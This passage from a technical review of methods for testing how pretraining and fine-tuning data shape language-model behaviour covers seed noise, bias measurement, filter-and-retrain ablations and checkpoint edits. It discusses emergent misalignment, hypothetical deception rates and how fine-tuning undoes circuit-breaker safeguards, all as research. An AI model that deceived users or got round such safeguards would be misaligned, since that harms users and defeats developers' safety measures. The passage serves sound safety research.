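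Post-training can undo the cutoff. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour, and after post-training an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers made up of words from a passage written before 1913, plus common function words, though they still used modern models to write some questions and select examples. Testing the base models avoids this problem but offers limited evidence about how an assistant would behave.

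## Suites that vary only the corpus, and the noise between runs

Talkie and its modern twin are a useful comparison because they were trained in the same way on different text. But with only one run on each corpus, a difference in their behaviour could be due to chance or to any of the many differences between the two corpora. Two public suites help with these problems. DataDecide applies one training procedure to 25 corpora, and PolyPythias repeats the same training on one corpus with ten seeds, which shows how much models vary when trained on the same content.

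### Twenty-five corpora, one training procedure

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) describes 1,050 models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three seeds each. The sizes range from about 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens at the largest size. The researchers completed all three runs only at the largest size. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third early to save computing power.

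DataDecide calls its corpora "data recipes". Some are well-known collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are versions of Dolma without code, without Reddit, or without Flan, a set of instruction examples. The rest are filtered versions of web corpora, and mixtures that are 25, 50 or 75 per cent DCLM and the remainder Dolma.

Models of the same size share an architecture, a tokenizer, a learning rate and a token budget, and none went through post-training. This removes several confounds that affect comparisons of released models. Crawl date, filtering, deduplication and practice questions still vary, because they are properties of the corpus. C4, for example, comes from a crawl of April 2019, while the Falcon corpus draws on crawls up to June 2023 and had stricter filtering and deduplication. A gap between models trained on these two corpora is good evidence about the effect of replacing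 one whole corpus with the other, but it doesn't identify which of their differences caused the gap.

The versions of Dolma without one source come closer to testing a claim about content. But removing Reddit removes conversation, slang and personal opinion together, and the other sources then make up a larger share of the training text.

### When a small-scale result carries upward

Developers usually test corpora on small models because large runs cost too much. To check how well this works, Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 corpus recipes at each model size and compared each ranking with the results at 1 billion parameters. They ranked the recipes by accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and, at the largest size, over three seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better recipe in about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs, using about 2 per cent of the computing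 power of a full-size run. Chance would get half the pairs right, so the small models are useful guides, but they were wrong about roughly 60 pairs.

Some of those errors occur when one recipe does better at small sizes and another at large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, but found them hard to tell from noise. Fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating should in principle predict a crossover, but none of the eight methods they tried beat the simple ranking for the same computing power.

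How well the recipes' order could be predicted also depended on the test. Very small models were enough for easy science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the largest models. Tests worked well when the recipes' scores were far apart, repeated runs gave similar scores, or both. On two programming tests, small models solved too little for their accuracy to be informative. Replacing accuracy with the probability a model gave to the correct answer raised the share of correct predictions on those tests from near chance to about 80 per cent, but the same change did not help on two maths tests.

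A finding from small models is therefore most likely to hold for larger ones if:

- the small models already show the behaviour to a measurable degree
- the difference between corpora clearly exceeds the noise between runs
- the difference appears at several sizes without shrinking as models grow
- the claim is about which corpus produces more of the behaviour, not how much more.

The evidence covers only base models, trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, across an eightfold range of parameter counts. It offers little support for assuming that a result about deception in a model with 150 million parameters would also hold for a commercial assistant.

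### Ten runs on the same text

*PolyPythias* keeps the corpus fixed and varies the random seed. It includes ten runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the Pile with the same settings. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. On two science tests, agreement between models with different seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about five times in eight. A difference between two models on a handful of questions is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their corpora.

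In two of the ten runs at the largest size, those with seeds 3 and 4, the training loss spiked and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. A researcher with only one run per corpus could easily mistake such a failure for an effect of the text. Checking the training loss helps, provided that the researcher sets the rule for excluding runs before looking at the behaviour of interest.

In these ten-seed sets, the seed changes the initial weights and the data order. It also changes which documents share a training sequence, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences. To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, the PolyPythias release includes extra models with 160 million parameters, some meant to vary only the data order and others only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*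 (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used these models to study which kinds of text move a model towards its final weights at each stage of training. The pattern varied somewhat with data order and hardly at all with initial weights.

The second result is unreliable because the released "weight-seed" models did not start from different weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained two replacements that did. Then they fine-tuned "teacher" models to favour a particular animal, trained "student" models on number sequences that the teachers wrote, and tested whether the students picked up the preference. They counted a student as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97 per cent of the students succeeded. This fell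 to 47 per cent when the two models had the same initial weights but a different data order, and to 16 per cent when they had the same data order but different initial weights.

Initial weights seem to have a lasting influence on how compatible two models are, perhaps a larger one than data order. This is weak evidence of how much each factor changes a test score. Most claims about a corpus don't require separating the two effects, since the estimand averages over both factors.

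### Social bias in more than 780 checkpoints

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used both suites, along with checkpoints of OLMo 2 and the original Pythia, to study where social bias comes from. Its main tests were CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 sentence pairs, and StereoSet, with 2,106. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length.

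A CrowS-Pairs score of 50 per cent should mean no preference, but the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46 per cent before any training, and 21 per cent on the pairs about religion. Differences between models are therefore easier to interpret than distance from 50. The same model reached 58 per cent within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, finished pretraining at 60 per cent, and stayed there after post-training.

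Bias on CrowS-Pairs rose with general language ability across that model's pretraining checkpoints (correlation 0.90). The correlation is weak evidence of a link, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will be correlated.

Yahia and colleagues' corpus analysis is more informative. For each pair, they measured how strongly the word the sentences share is associated with each of the contrasting words, using pointwise mutual information:

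PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

PMI is zero if u and v appear within 40 words of each other as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together twice as often as that. For a pair that calls Italians lazy or diligent, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". They took the counts for OLMo 2 from a sample of its web text, and those for Pythia from about the first 21 billion tokens of its training data.

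They then calculated partial correlations between this difference and the model's preference. They converted every variable to ranks, used regressions to remove what word frequency and sentence length could predict, and correlated what was left. There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both models on both tests. It then remained fairly stable, including through post-training for OLMo 2. It was also positive for most individual types of bias.

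Untrained models show no correlation, so the wording of the pairs probably didn't produce the result. But this is still an adjusted count, and it can't show whether a model learned from explicit statements of a stereotype or from words that appear close together.

Yahia and colleagues also disrupted a model's internal representation of the shared word, which weakened the preference, and then restored the original values one position and layer at a time to see which brought the preference back. Values from the base model worked about as well in the assistant as the assistant's own, and vice versa. Their evidence supports the claim that these developers' post-training left the preferences mostly intact. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, because post-training designed to remove the preferences might do better. Sentence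 probabilities are also only indirect evidence of what an assistant tells its users.

### Is a difference between recipes larger than the noise?

To study pretraining choices, Yahia and colleagues compared the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, and then DataDecide's 25 recipes at 1 billion parameters, with one run per recipe. The standard deviations of the bias scores, in percentage points, include the following:

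| Score | Sentence pairs | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| StereoSet, overall | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, religion | 79 | 2.74 | 2.70 |

The physical-appearance score ranged over 19.44 points across the seeds, from 45.83 to 65.28 per cent, a difference of 14 of the 72 sentence pairs. The gender score's range of 4.38 points also amounts to 14 pairs, but out of 320. *PolyPythias* attributes much of the variation in its gender-bias measures to unreliable tests rather than to real differences between models.

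Scores for physical-appearance bias varied less across 25 corpora than across ten runs on one corpus, so they provide no evidence that the choice of corpus affects this bias. Yahia and colleagues report that every version of Dolma with a source removed scored higher on this bias than full Dolma did. But all these comparisons use the same single run on full Dolma. If that run scored low by chance, removing any source would seem to raise the score.

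If a score has standard deviation σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ from chance alone, because both runs are noisy. That is 1.71 points for CrowS-Pairs and 1.19 for StereoSet. As a rough guide, a difference smaller than about twice that could easily be due to chance.

| Change of recipe | Test | Change in score | Multiple of chance variation |
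|---|---|---|---|
| Pure DCLM to 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | StereoSet | +1.57 | 1.3 |
| Pure Dolma to 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | StereoSet | +2.52 | 2.1 |
| Quality filter on Falcon and Common Crawl text | CrowS-Pairs | +3.70 | 2.2 |
| Same quality filter on DCLM | CrowS-Pairs | −1.85 | 1.1 |
| Strict educational filter on DCLM | CrowS-Pairs | −7.15 | 4.2 |

The mixture with 75 per cent DCLM scored 63.49 per cent on StereoSet, above both pure Dolma (60.97) and pure DCLM (61.92). Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that mixing corpora has irregular effects. But the mixture beat pure DCLM by only 1.57 points, which is well within the noise between runs. Scores across the five proportions they compared spanned 2.5 points, and five runs on identical data would typically span about 2.

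The quality filter, which keeps the top 10 per cent of documents, raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one corpus and lowered it on the other. The drop alone could be chance. The difference between the two changes is more convincing, because it is 5.55 points, 2.3 times the chance variation for a comparison of four runs. However, the study could have highlighted many other contrasts, and on StereoSet the filter raised the score on both corpora. DCLM had also been through a similar filter before, so filtering it again is a different treatment from filtering the other corpus.

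Keeping only the 3 per cent of DCLM documents that a classifier rated most educational made the clearest difference, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15 to 52.00. Keeping 10 per cent lowered it to 55.40. Noise is unlikely to explain the drop, but the results don't show which property of the selected documents caused it. Training on educational text in general doesn't fully explain it, because the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57.19.

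All these calculations estimate the noise from models that are less than half the size, have a different architecture and were trained on a different corpus. The true noise at 1 billion parameters could be smaller or larger. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between full-size runs for some recipes on most of their accuracy tests. The estimate also depends on the two failed Pythia runs, which had the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores. Without them, the standard deviation across seeds falls from 1.21 to 0.73 on CrowS-Pairs and from 0.84 to 0.58 on StereoSet, and the mixture's lead over pure DCLM becomes a borderline result. DataDecide includes two more complete runs of every recipe at this size, so testing those would measure the noise directly without any new training.

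### Error bars over prompts, test items and training runs

An error bar estimates how much a score would vary if someone repeated part of a study, so its meaning depends on which part. Error bars over prompts show the variation from rewording the same questions. Error bars over test items show the variation from using different questions of the same kind. Error bars over training runs show the variation from retraining the model on the same corpus with a different seed.

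A claim that content causes a behaviour needs error bars over training runs, because the effect is a difference between the averages of many possible models. Suppose a researcher trains R models on each of two corpora and gives them all the same N test items. The variance of the estimated effect is roughly

2a/R + 2b/(RN) + c/N

Here a is the variation between runs in the overall tendency, b is the variation between runs in answers to individual items, and c is the variation between items in the effect of the corpus. Adding items shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, so with one run per corpus the variance cannot fall below 2a, however many items there are.

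Yahia and colleagues' 95 per cent intervals for individual recipes, about 2.4 points either way on CrowS-Pairs, reflect only the choice of items, while their interval for the average of the ten Pythia models, from 50.58 to 51.99, reflects the choice of seeds. A study of deception might test one model from each of two corpora on 50 scenarios, with ten wordings of each scenario and 20 sampled answers per wording. The 10,000 answers per model would give very narrow error bars, but there would still be only one training run per corpus. The study could therefore show that the two models differ, but not that their corpora are the reason.

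The seed results also indicate how many runs a study needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of runs per corpus is about

15.7 × σ² / d²

With noise of 0.84 points between runs on StereoSet, detecting a 1-point difference between corpora takes about a dozen runs on each. Three runs per corpus, as in DataDecide, would be enough to detect a difference of about 2 points in the overall StereoSet score, but a difference in the physical-appearance score would have to be 13 or 14 points.

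## Removing content and retraining from scratch

In a filter-and-retrain ablation, the researcher removes chosen content from a corpus, trains a new model on the rest and compares it with a model trained on the full corpus. DataDecide's versions of Dolma without code or without Reddit are simple examples. An overlooked common cause of the content and the behaviour can distort an adjusted count, but an ablation avoids this problem because the researcher decides how the two corpora differ. The result still depends on how well the filter works, what text replaces the removed documents, and how much models vary between runs.

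### Six steps

1. Define the content. "Text about deceptive AI" could mean every document that mentions the idea or only stories in which a machine deceives someone. Two careful readers should usually agree on whether a document counts.
2. Build a filter. A keyword list is cheap enough to run on a whole corpus, while a classifier can take context into account.
3. Measure the filter's errors. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter flags.
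4. Decide what fills the gap. The new run can be shorter, repeat some of the remaining text or use new documents.
5. Train both models with the same recipe, ideally with several seeds each.
6. Test the target behaviour, along with control behaviours that the removal should leave alone.

### Kandpal and colleagues' retrained model

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* to test a correlation between document counts and accuracy on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did.

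Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked human answers to another set of questions and found that people did best on those with the fewest matching documents. This is only weak evidence that questions about rare facts aren't harder, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" gives a better test by retraining a model without the relevant documents. The first model, with 4.8 billion parameters, was trained on all of C4. The researchers then sampled 100 questions from each range of matching-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document that matched them, which was about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did about as badly as the first on questions that originally had only a few matching documents,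 but significantly worse on questions that had lost many.

Both models made a single pass through their data, so the second trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing only questions whose documents they had deleted. That doesn't separate the effect of the deletion from that of the shorter run, because a generally weaker model would also lose most on the questions the first model could answer, which were mainly those with many documents. Training a third model on a random 70 per cent of C4 would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter run. The shorter run probably caused only a small part of it, since Kandpal and colleagues note that even five times as much data usually improves accuracy only a little.

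The experiment is good evidence that the matching documents helped the model answer these questions, but weaker evidence about which text in them mattered. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 per cent contained something relevant and the rest contained nothing useful.

### A filter with 90 per cent recall

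Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 10,000 of which are stories about machines that deceive their operators. A filter flags 20,000 documents, including 9,000 of these stories.

| | Relevant stories | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 979,000 | 980,000 |

The filter has 90 per cent recall and 45 per cent precision. It reduces the stories' share of the corpus from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so the experiment measures the effect of a tenfold reduction, not complete removal. If a few hundred stories are enough to teach the behaviour, both models will learn it, and the comparison will show no effect even though the stories caused the behaviour.

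A model can still learn from the documents that a filter misses. *DETER* (2026) reports that a classifier set to the best balance of precision and recall would leave 15 per cent of medical documents in a pretraining corpus, and that a model's predictions of medical text improve quickly when even a few such documents get through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the older example of GPT-2, which was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from the small amount that some of them contained.

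Content that is missed during removal sometimes has little effect. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to 18.7 per cent of unrelated questions. Training without 76 per cent of the bad examples reduced this rate to 2.7 per cent, and training without 97 per cent reduced it to zero. Some harmless examples were also removed, and this was fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but the result suggests that models need far more than a few examples to learn some behaviours.

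The 11,000 other documents can cause the opposite error. They are only about 1 per cent of the irrelevant text, but the filter did not pick them at random. Many may be news reports about robots, chess computers and software failures. If the test describes a software agent managing a company's email, a model trained on less of this text may follow the scenario less well and choose the harmful option less often. The researcher would then see an effect that was not caused by removing stories about deception. Control questions about ordinary software could reveal the problem.

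Rathi and Radford measured this kind of collateral damage by removing medical text and checking how well the models still predicted biology papers. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed biology prediction less than removing whole documents. Removing tokens also reduced medical ability more. When documents were removed, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When tokens were removed, that fraction fell to less than a seven-thousandth. The estimated effect of removing medical text therefore depends heavily on whether the filter works on documents or tokens.

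Precision is easy to measure, because people can read a sample of what the filter flagged. Recall is harder to measure, because missed documents are rare. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would contain about one of the missed stories. Researchers therefore often measure recall on a separate set of labelled documents, which may not resemble the corpus. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on documents that a language model had written. A prompted version of Claude did best. But when they used it to check another classifier's decisions on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data.

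### Deep Ignorance: the filter

The most thorough public ablation so far is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous topics. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their labelled papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the corpus. The rest went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents.

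The blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent on labelled documents and a precision of 44 or 58 per cent, depending on the test set. Recall on the web is probably lower, because the terms came from the same collection of papers as many of the test documents. The only web pages in the test sets were also ones that the blocklist had flagged, so the tests included no relevant web pages that the blocklist had missed. Precision is probably much lower on the web too. With a less cautious threshold, the classifier agreed with the blocklist on only about one in nine of the flagged pretraining documents.

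### Deep Ignorance: the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture, each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. To make up for the removed text, they trained the filtered models twice on part of the remaining pretraining data. In one version of the midtraining data, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

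The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on it, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. The scores, in per cent, were:

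| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on either version of the hazardous questions. Filtering removed almost all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the cloze version, and between a third and a half of it on multiple choice. Each row is a single model, so the table does not directly measure how much scores vary between runs. But all four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on both versions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

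The filter might also have removed text that gave the model practice at answering multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 practice questions, after filtering those with the blocklist too. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous questions. The gap between them stayed close to ten points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain it.

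The evidence that filtering preserved general ability is less precise. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, one of the filtered models scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered model scored 47 per cent. Removing virology seems unlikely to improve this score, so the gap probably comes from noise or from the replacement text. If such factors can move a score by seven points, a real loss of two or three points on a single test would be easy to miss.

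O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse. In the blog post for EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the developers claim only that the models resist this kind of tampering, because they expect enough good data to overcome it. They also applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. This supports the view that the filtered models had never learned much of the material, whereas circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

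The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The removed documents had therefore supplied facts rather than the ability to understand and apply them.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a drop equal to a third of the original margin over guessing. There was no significant loss on other tests.

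It is unclear whether such results carry over to dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

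### Control removals

Replacing the removed text to keep the number of tokens the same avoids the shorter training run in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment. However, any change in the model's behaviour could then be due to the replacement text as well as the removal.

Removing an equal number of random documents shows what would have happened without targeting. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses this kind of baseline, comparing models pretrained on 172 billion filtered tokens with models pretrained on the same number drawn at random.

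Rosser and Lee's main experiment shows why this control matters, though it too involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that had become more common, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to look for the examples most responsible, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusing harmful requests. In one test, as they removed more examples, presenting both sides became less common at about the same rate whether a language model chose the examples or they were chosen at random. Without the random control, the decline would have seemed to prove that the model's chosen examples were responsible.

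*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar check on fine-tuning data. A forecasting method picked 244 of 1,000 examples, and deleting them reduced misalignment more than random deletion did in two models, but less in GPT-4.1. The data had caused little misalignment, so neither kind of deletion could reduce it much.

A random control matches the amount of text removed but not its subject. In the invented example, random removal would remove little of the news about robots and software. A better control would remove the 11,000 wrongly flagged documents plus another 9,000 like them, and keep all the stories about deception. Any difference between this model and the filtered one would come from losing the 9,000 stories instead of 9,000 similar documents without the deception. O'Brien and colleagues partly achieved this by replacing the removed midtraining documents with other technical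 documents that their classifier had cleared.

### When other documents teach the same thing

Removing a large amount of text from a corpus can have almost no effect on a model's test scores. Some websites use a file called robots.txt to refuse crawlers that collect text for AI. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed all documents from such sites from FineWeb-Edu, which made it 8 per cent smaller. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, for 100 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.5 per cent for the first model and 42.8 per cent for the second. A third model, trained on a corpus that also excluded 1,158 news publishers (another 4 per cent of the tokens), scored 42.6 per cent. It did no worse on questions about political claims and changing facts, where news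 should help most.

This doesn't mean that models learn nothing from news, because Fan and colleagues found that other sites had republished many of the articles. In the full corpus, 0.35 per cent of documents shared a 50-word sequence with a page from the *New York Times*. In the corpus without the restricted sites, which included the newspaper's own, the figure was 0.27 per cent. Even when nobody copies an article, other writers report the same events. Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia questions with many matching documents in one corpus tended to have many in others too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five corpora.

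Medical text may be harder to replace. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the restricted sites and continued training it with or without medical pages from those sites. Adding these pages raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent on a test of biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent on questions about public health and science. These differences are small and come from single runs, and the gain on biomedical research questions did not appear in a model with much less training.

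Removing examples can also fail because examples on unrelated subjects produce the same behaviour. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the OLMo model on coding problems alone, it still developed most of the behaviours they were studying, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the full set of fine-tuning examples used wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 per cent of the examples did not make the model use such wording less. Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already taught the model to imitate assistants, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text brings this out. If so, removing fine-tuning examples cannot remove the source of the behaviour.

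A null result from an ablation therefore does not show that the content is harmless. To look for redundancy, a researcher can remove two kinds of text separately and together. Suppose these are the rates at which four models deceive users:

| | Papers on AI safety kept | Papers on AI safety removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about deceptive machines kept | 12% | 12% |
| Stories about deceptive machines removed | 12% | 4% |

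Removing either kind of text alone has no effect, while removing both lowers the rate by 8 points. The drawback of testing every combination is that each extra kind of text doubles the number of models to train.

### Deleting bad examples and correcting them

Deleting harmful text and replacing it can have different effects. Epifano compared the two in *Correct, Don't Delete* (September 2026), but he did so in fine-tuning, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to pretraining on a web corpus. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. Training on harmful data from a narrow domain, such as this medical advice, can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

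Epifano picked a quarter or half of the bad examples at random. He either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones written by a language model. He kept the number of training steps the same in every run. The misalignment rates below are averages over three seeds.

| Edit | Bad advice as share of examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter of the bad advice | 43% | 26.8% |
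| Correct a quarter | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 33% | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the bad examples changed the misalignment rate by −1.7 points (95 per cent interval −5.4 to +2.0). Correcting the same examples changed it by −9.0 points (−11.2 to −6.8). The deletion result is inconclusive rather than null, because its interval includes a reduction of five points. Epifano counts an effect as equivalent to zero only if the whole interval falls within a margin he set in advance.

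The difference arises partly because deletion reduces the share of bad advice less than correction does. After a deletion, the spare training steps go to the remaining examples, many of which are also bad. But the correct answers must also have had an effect of their own, because deleting half of the bad advice produced a more misaligned model than correcting a quarter of it, even though the deletion left a smaller share of bad advice.

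Rewording a tenth of the bad examples without correcting them had no clear benefit, so the benefit of correction probably does not come from new wording. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to other medical questions reduced misalignment to 23.1 per cent, about halfway between the results for deletion alone and correction. Some of the benefit therefore comes from good medical advice in general, and the rest seems to come from correcting the particular bad answers.

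Results at other stages of training are less consistent. In preference tuning, Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* tested both removing selected pairs of answers and swapping which answer counted as better. According to Epifano, swapping reduced a harmful behaviour more than removal did in the largest edit, but not in two smaller ones. In pretraining, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that filtering out text about AI added little once the corpus included positive synthetic documents.

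Replacement text can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with deliberately false information about hazardous biology, but training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false information made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the answers.

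## Editing a stretch of training data and resuming from a checkpoint

Few researchers have the compute to retrain a model from scratch for every hypothesis. They can instead go back to a saved checkpoint, edit the text that came next in training, and repeat only that stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues described a general method for doing this and used it to test the link between co-occurrence and factual knowledge that earlier studies had inferred from counts.

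### From test items to edited documents

This method requires a model with public checkpoints, its training data in the original order, and saved optimizer states. The optimizer is the algorithm that turns prediction errors into weight changes. It keeps running averages of recent updates, so resuming without them would itself alter the training.

The researcher begins by choosing a set S of test items on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint, such as facts it has just learned. A matching function then links each document d in the preceding stretch of text to each item i:

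g(d, i) = 1 if d is relevant to i, and 0 otherwise

The hypothesis determines what "relevant" means. To test co-occurrence, g is 1 if the document contains both "Paris" and "France". A document matches the whole set if g(d, i) = 1 for at least one item in S. An intervention function then produces the new text:

f(d) = an edited version of d if d matches S, and d itself otherwise

The edit can be as small as a changed pronoun or as large as a replaced document. The researcher then resumes training from the checkpoint before the stretch, with the saved optimizer state and the original learning-rate schedule. Apart from the edits, the documents and their order stay the same. The estimated effect is the score on S after training on the edited text minus the score after rerunning the stretch with the original text.

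### Facts that OLMo 2 had just learned

Nadkarni and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of subject–relation–object triples, and covered 12 relations, such as capitals, citizenship and manufacturers. Each model had to pick the right object from a list of candidates.

The researchers counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered it correctly there and kept doing so until step 10,000 (1B model) or step 30,000 (7B model). The 1B model already answered at least 80 per cent of the learned facts correctly by step 4,000, and the 7B model did so by step 3,000, so the researchers edited early stretches of the training data. Each stretch had between 62 and 367 target facts.

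In one version of the edit, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of a target fact. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either. The new documents were unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, and over 96 per cent had exactly as many tokens as the documents they replaced. The edits changed these shares of the text:

| Model and steps | Both terms: documents | Both terms: tokens | Either term: documents | Either term: tokens |
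|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Replacing documents that contained both terms lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four stretches, averaged over five runs each. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common object for each relation. Replacing documents that contained either term removed all the learning, as measured against this baseline. Accuracy on all the other facts barely changed.

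The researchers also ran the edit in reverse, moving documents with both terms from the next stretch into the current one. The models then correctly answered questions about many, but not all, of the facts they would otherwise have learned later.

### Co-occurrence as one cause among several

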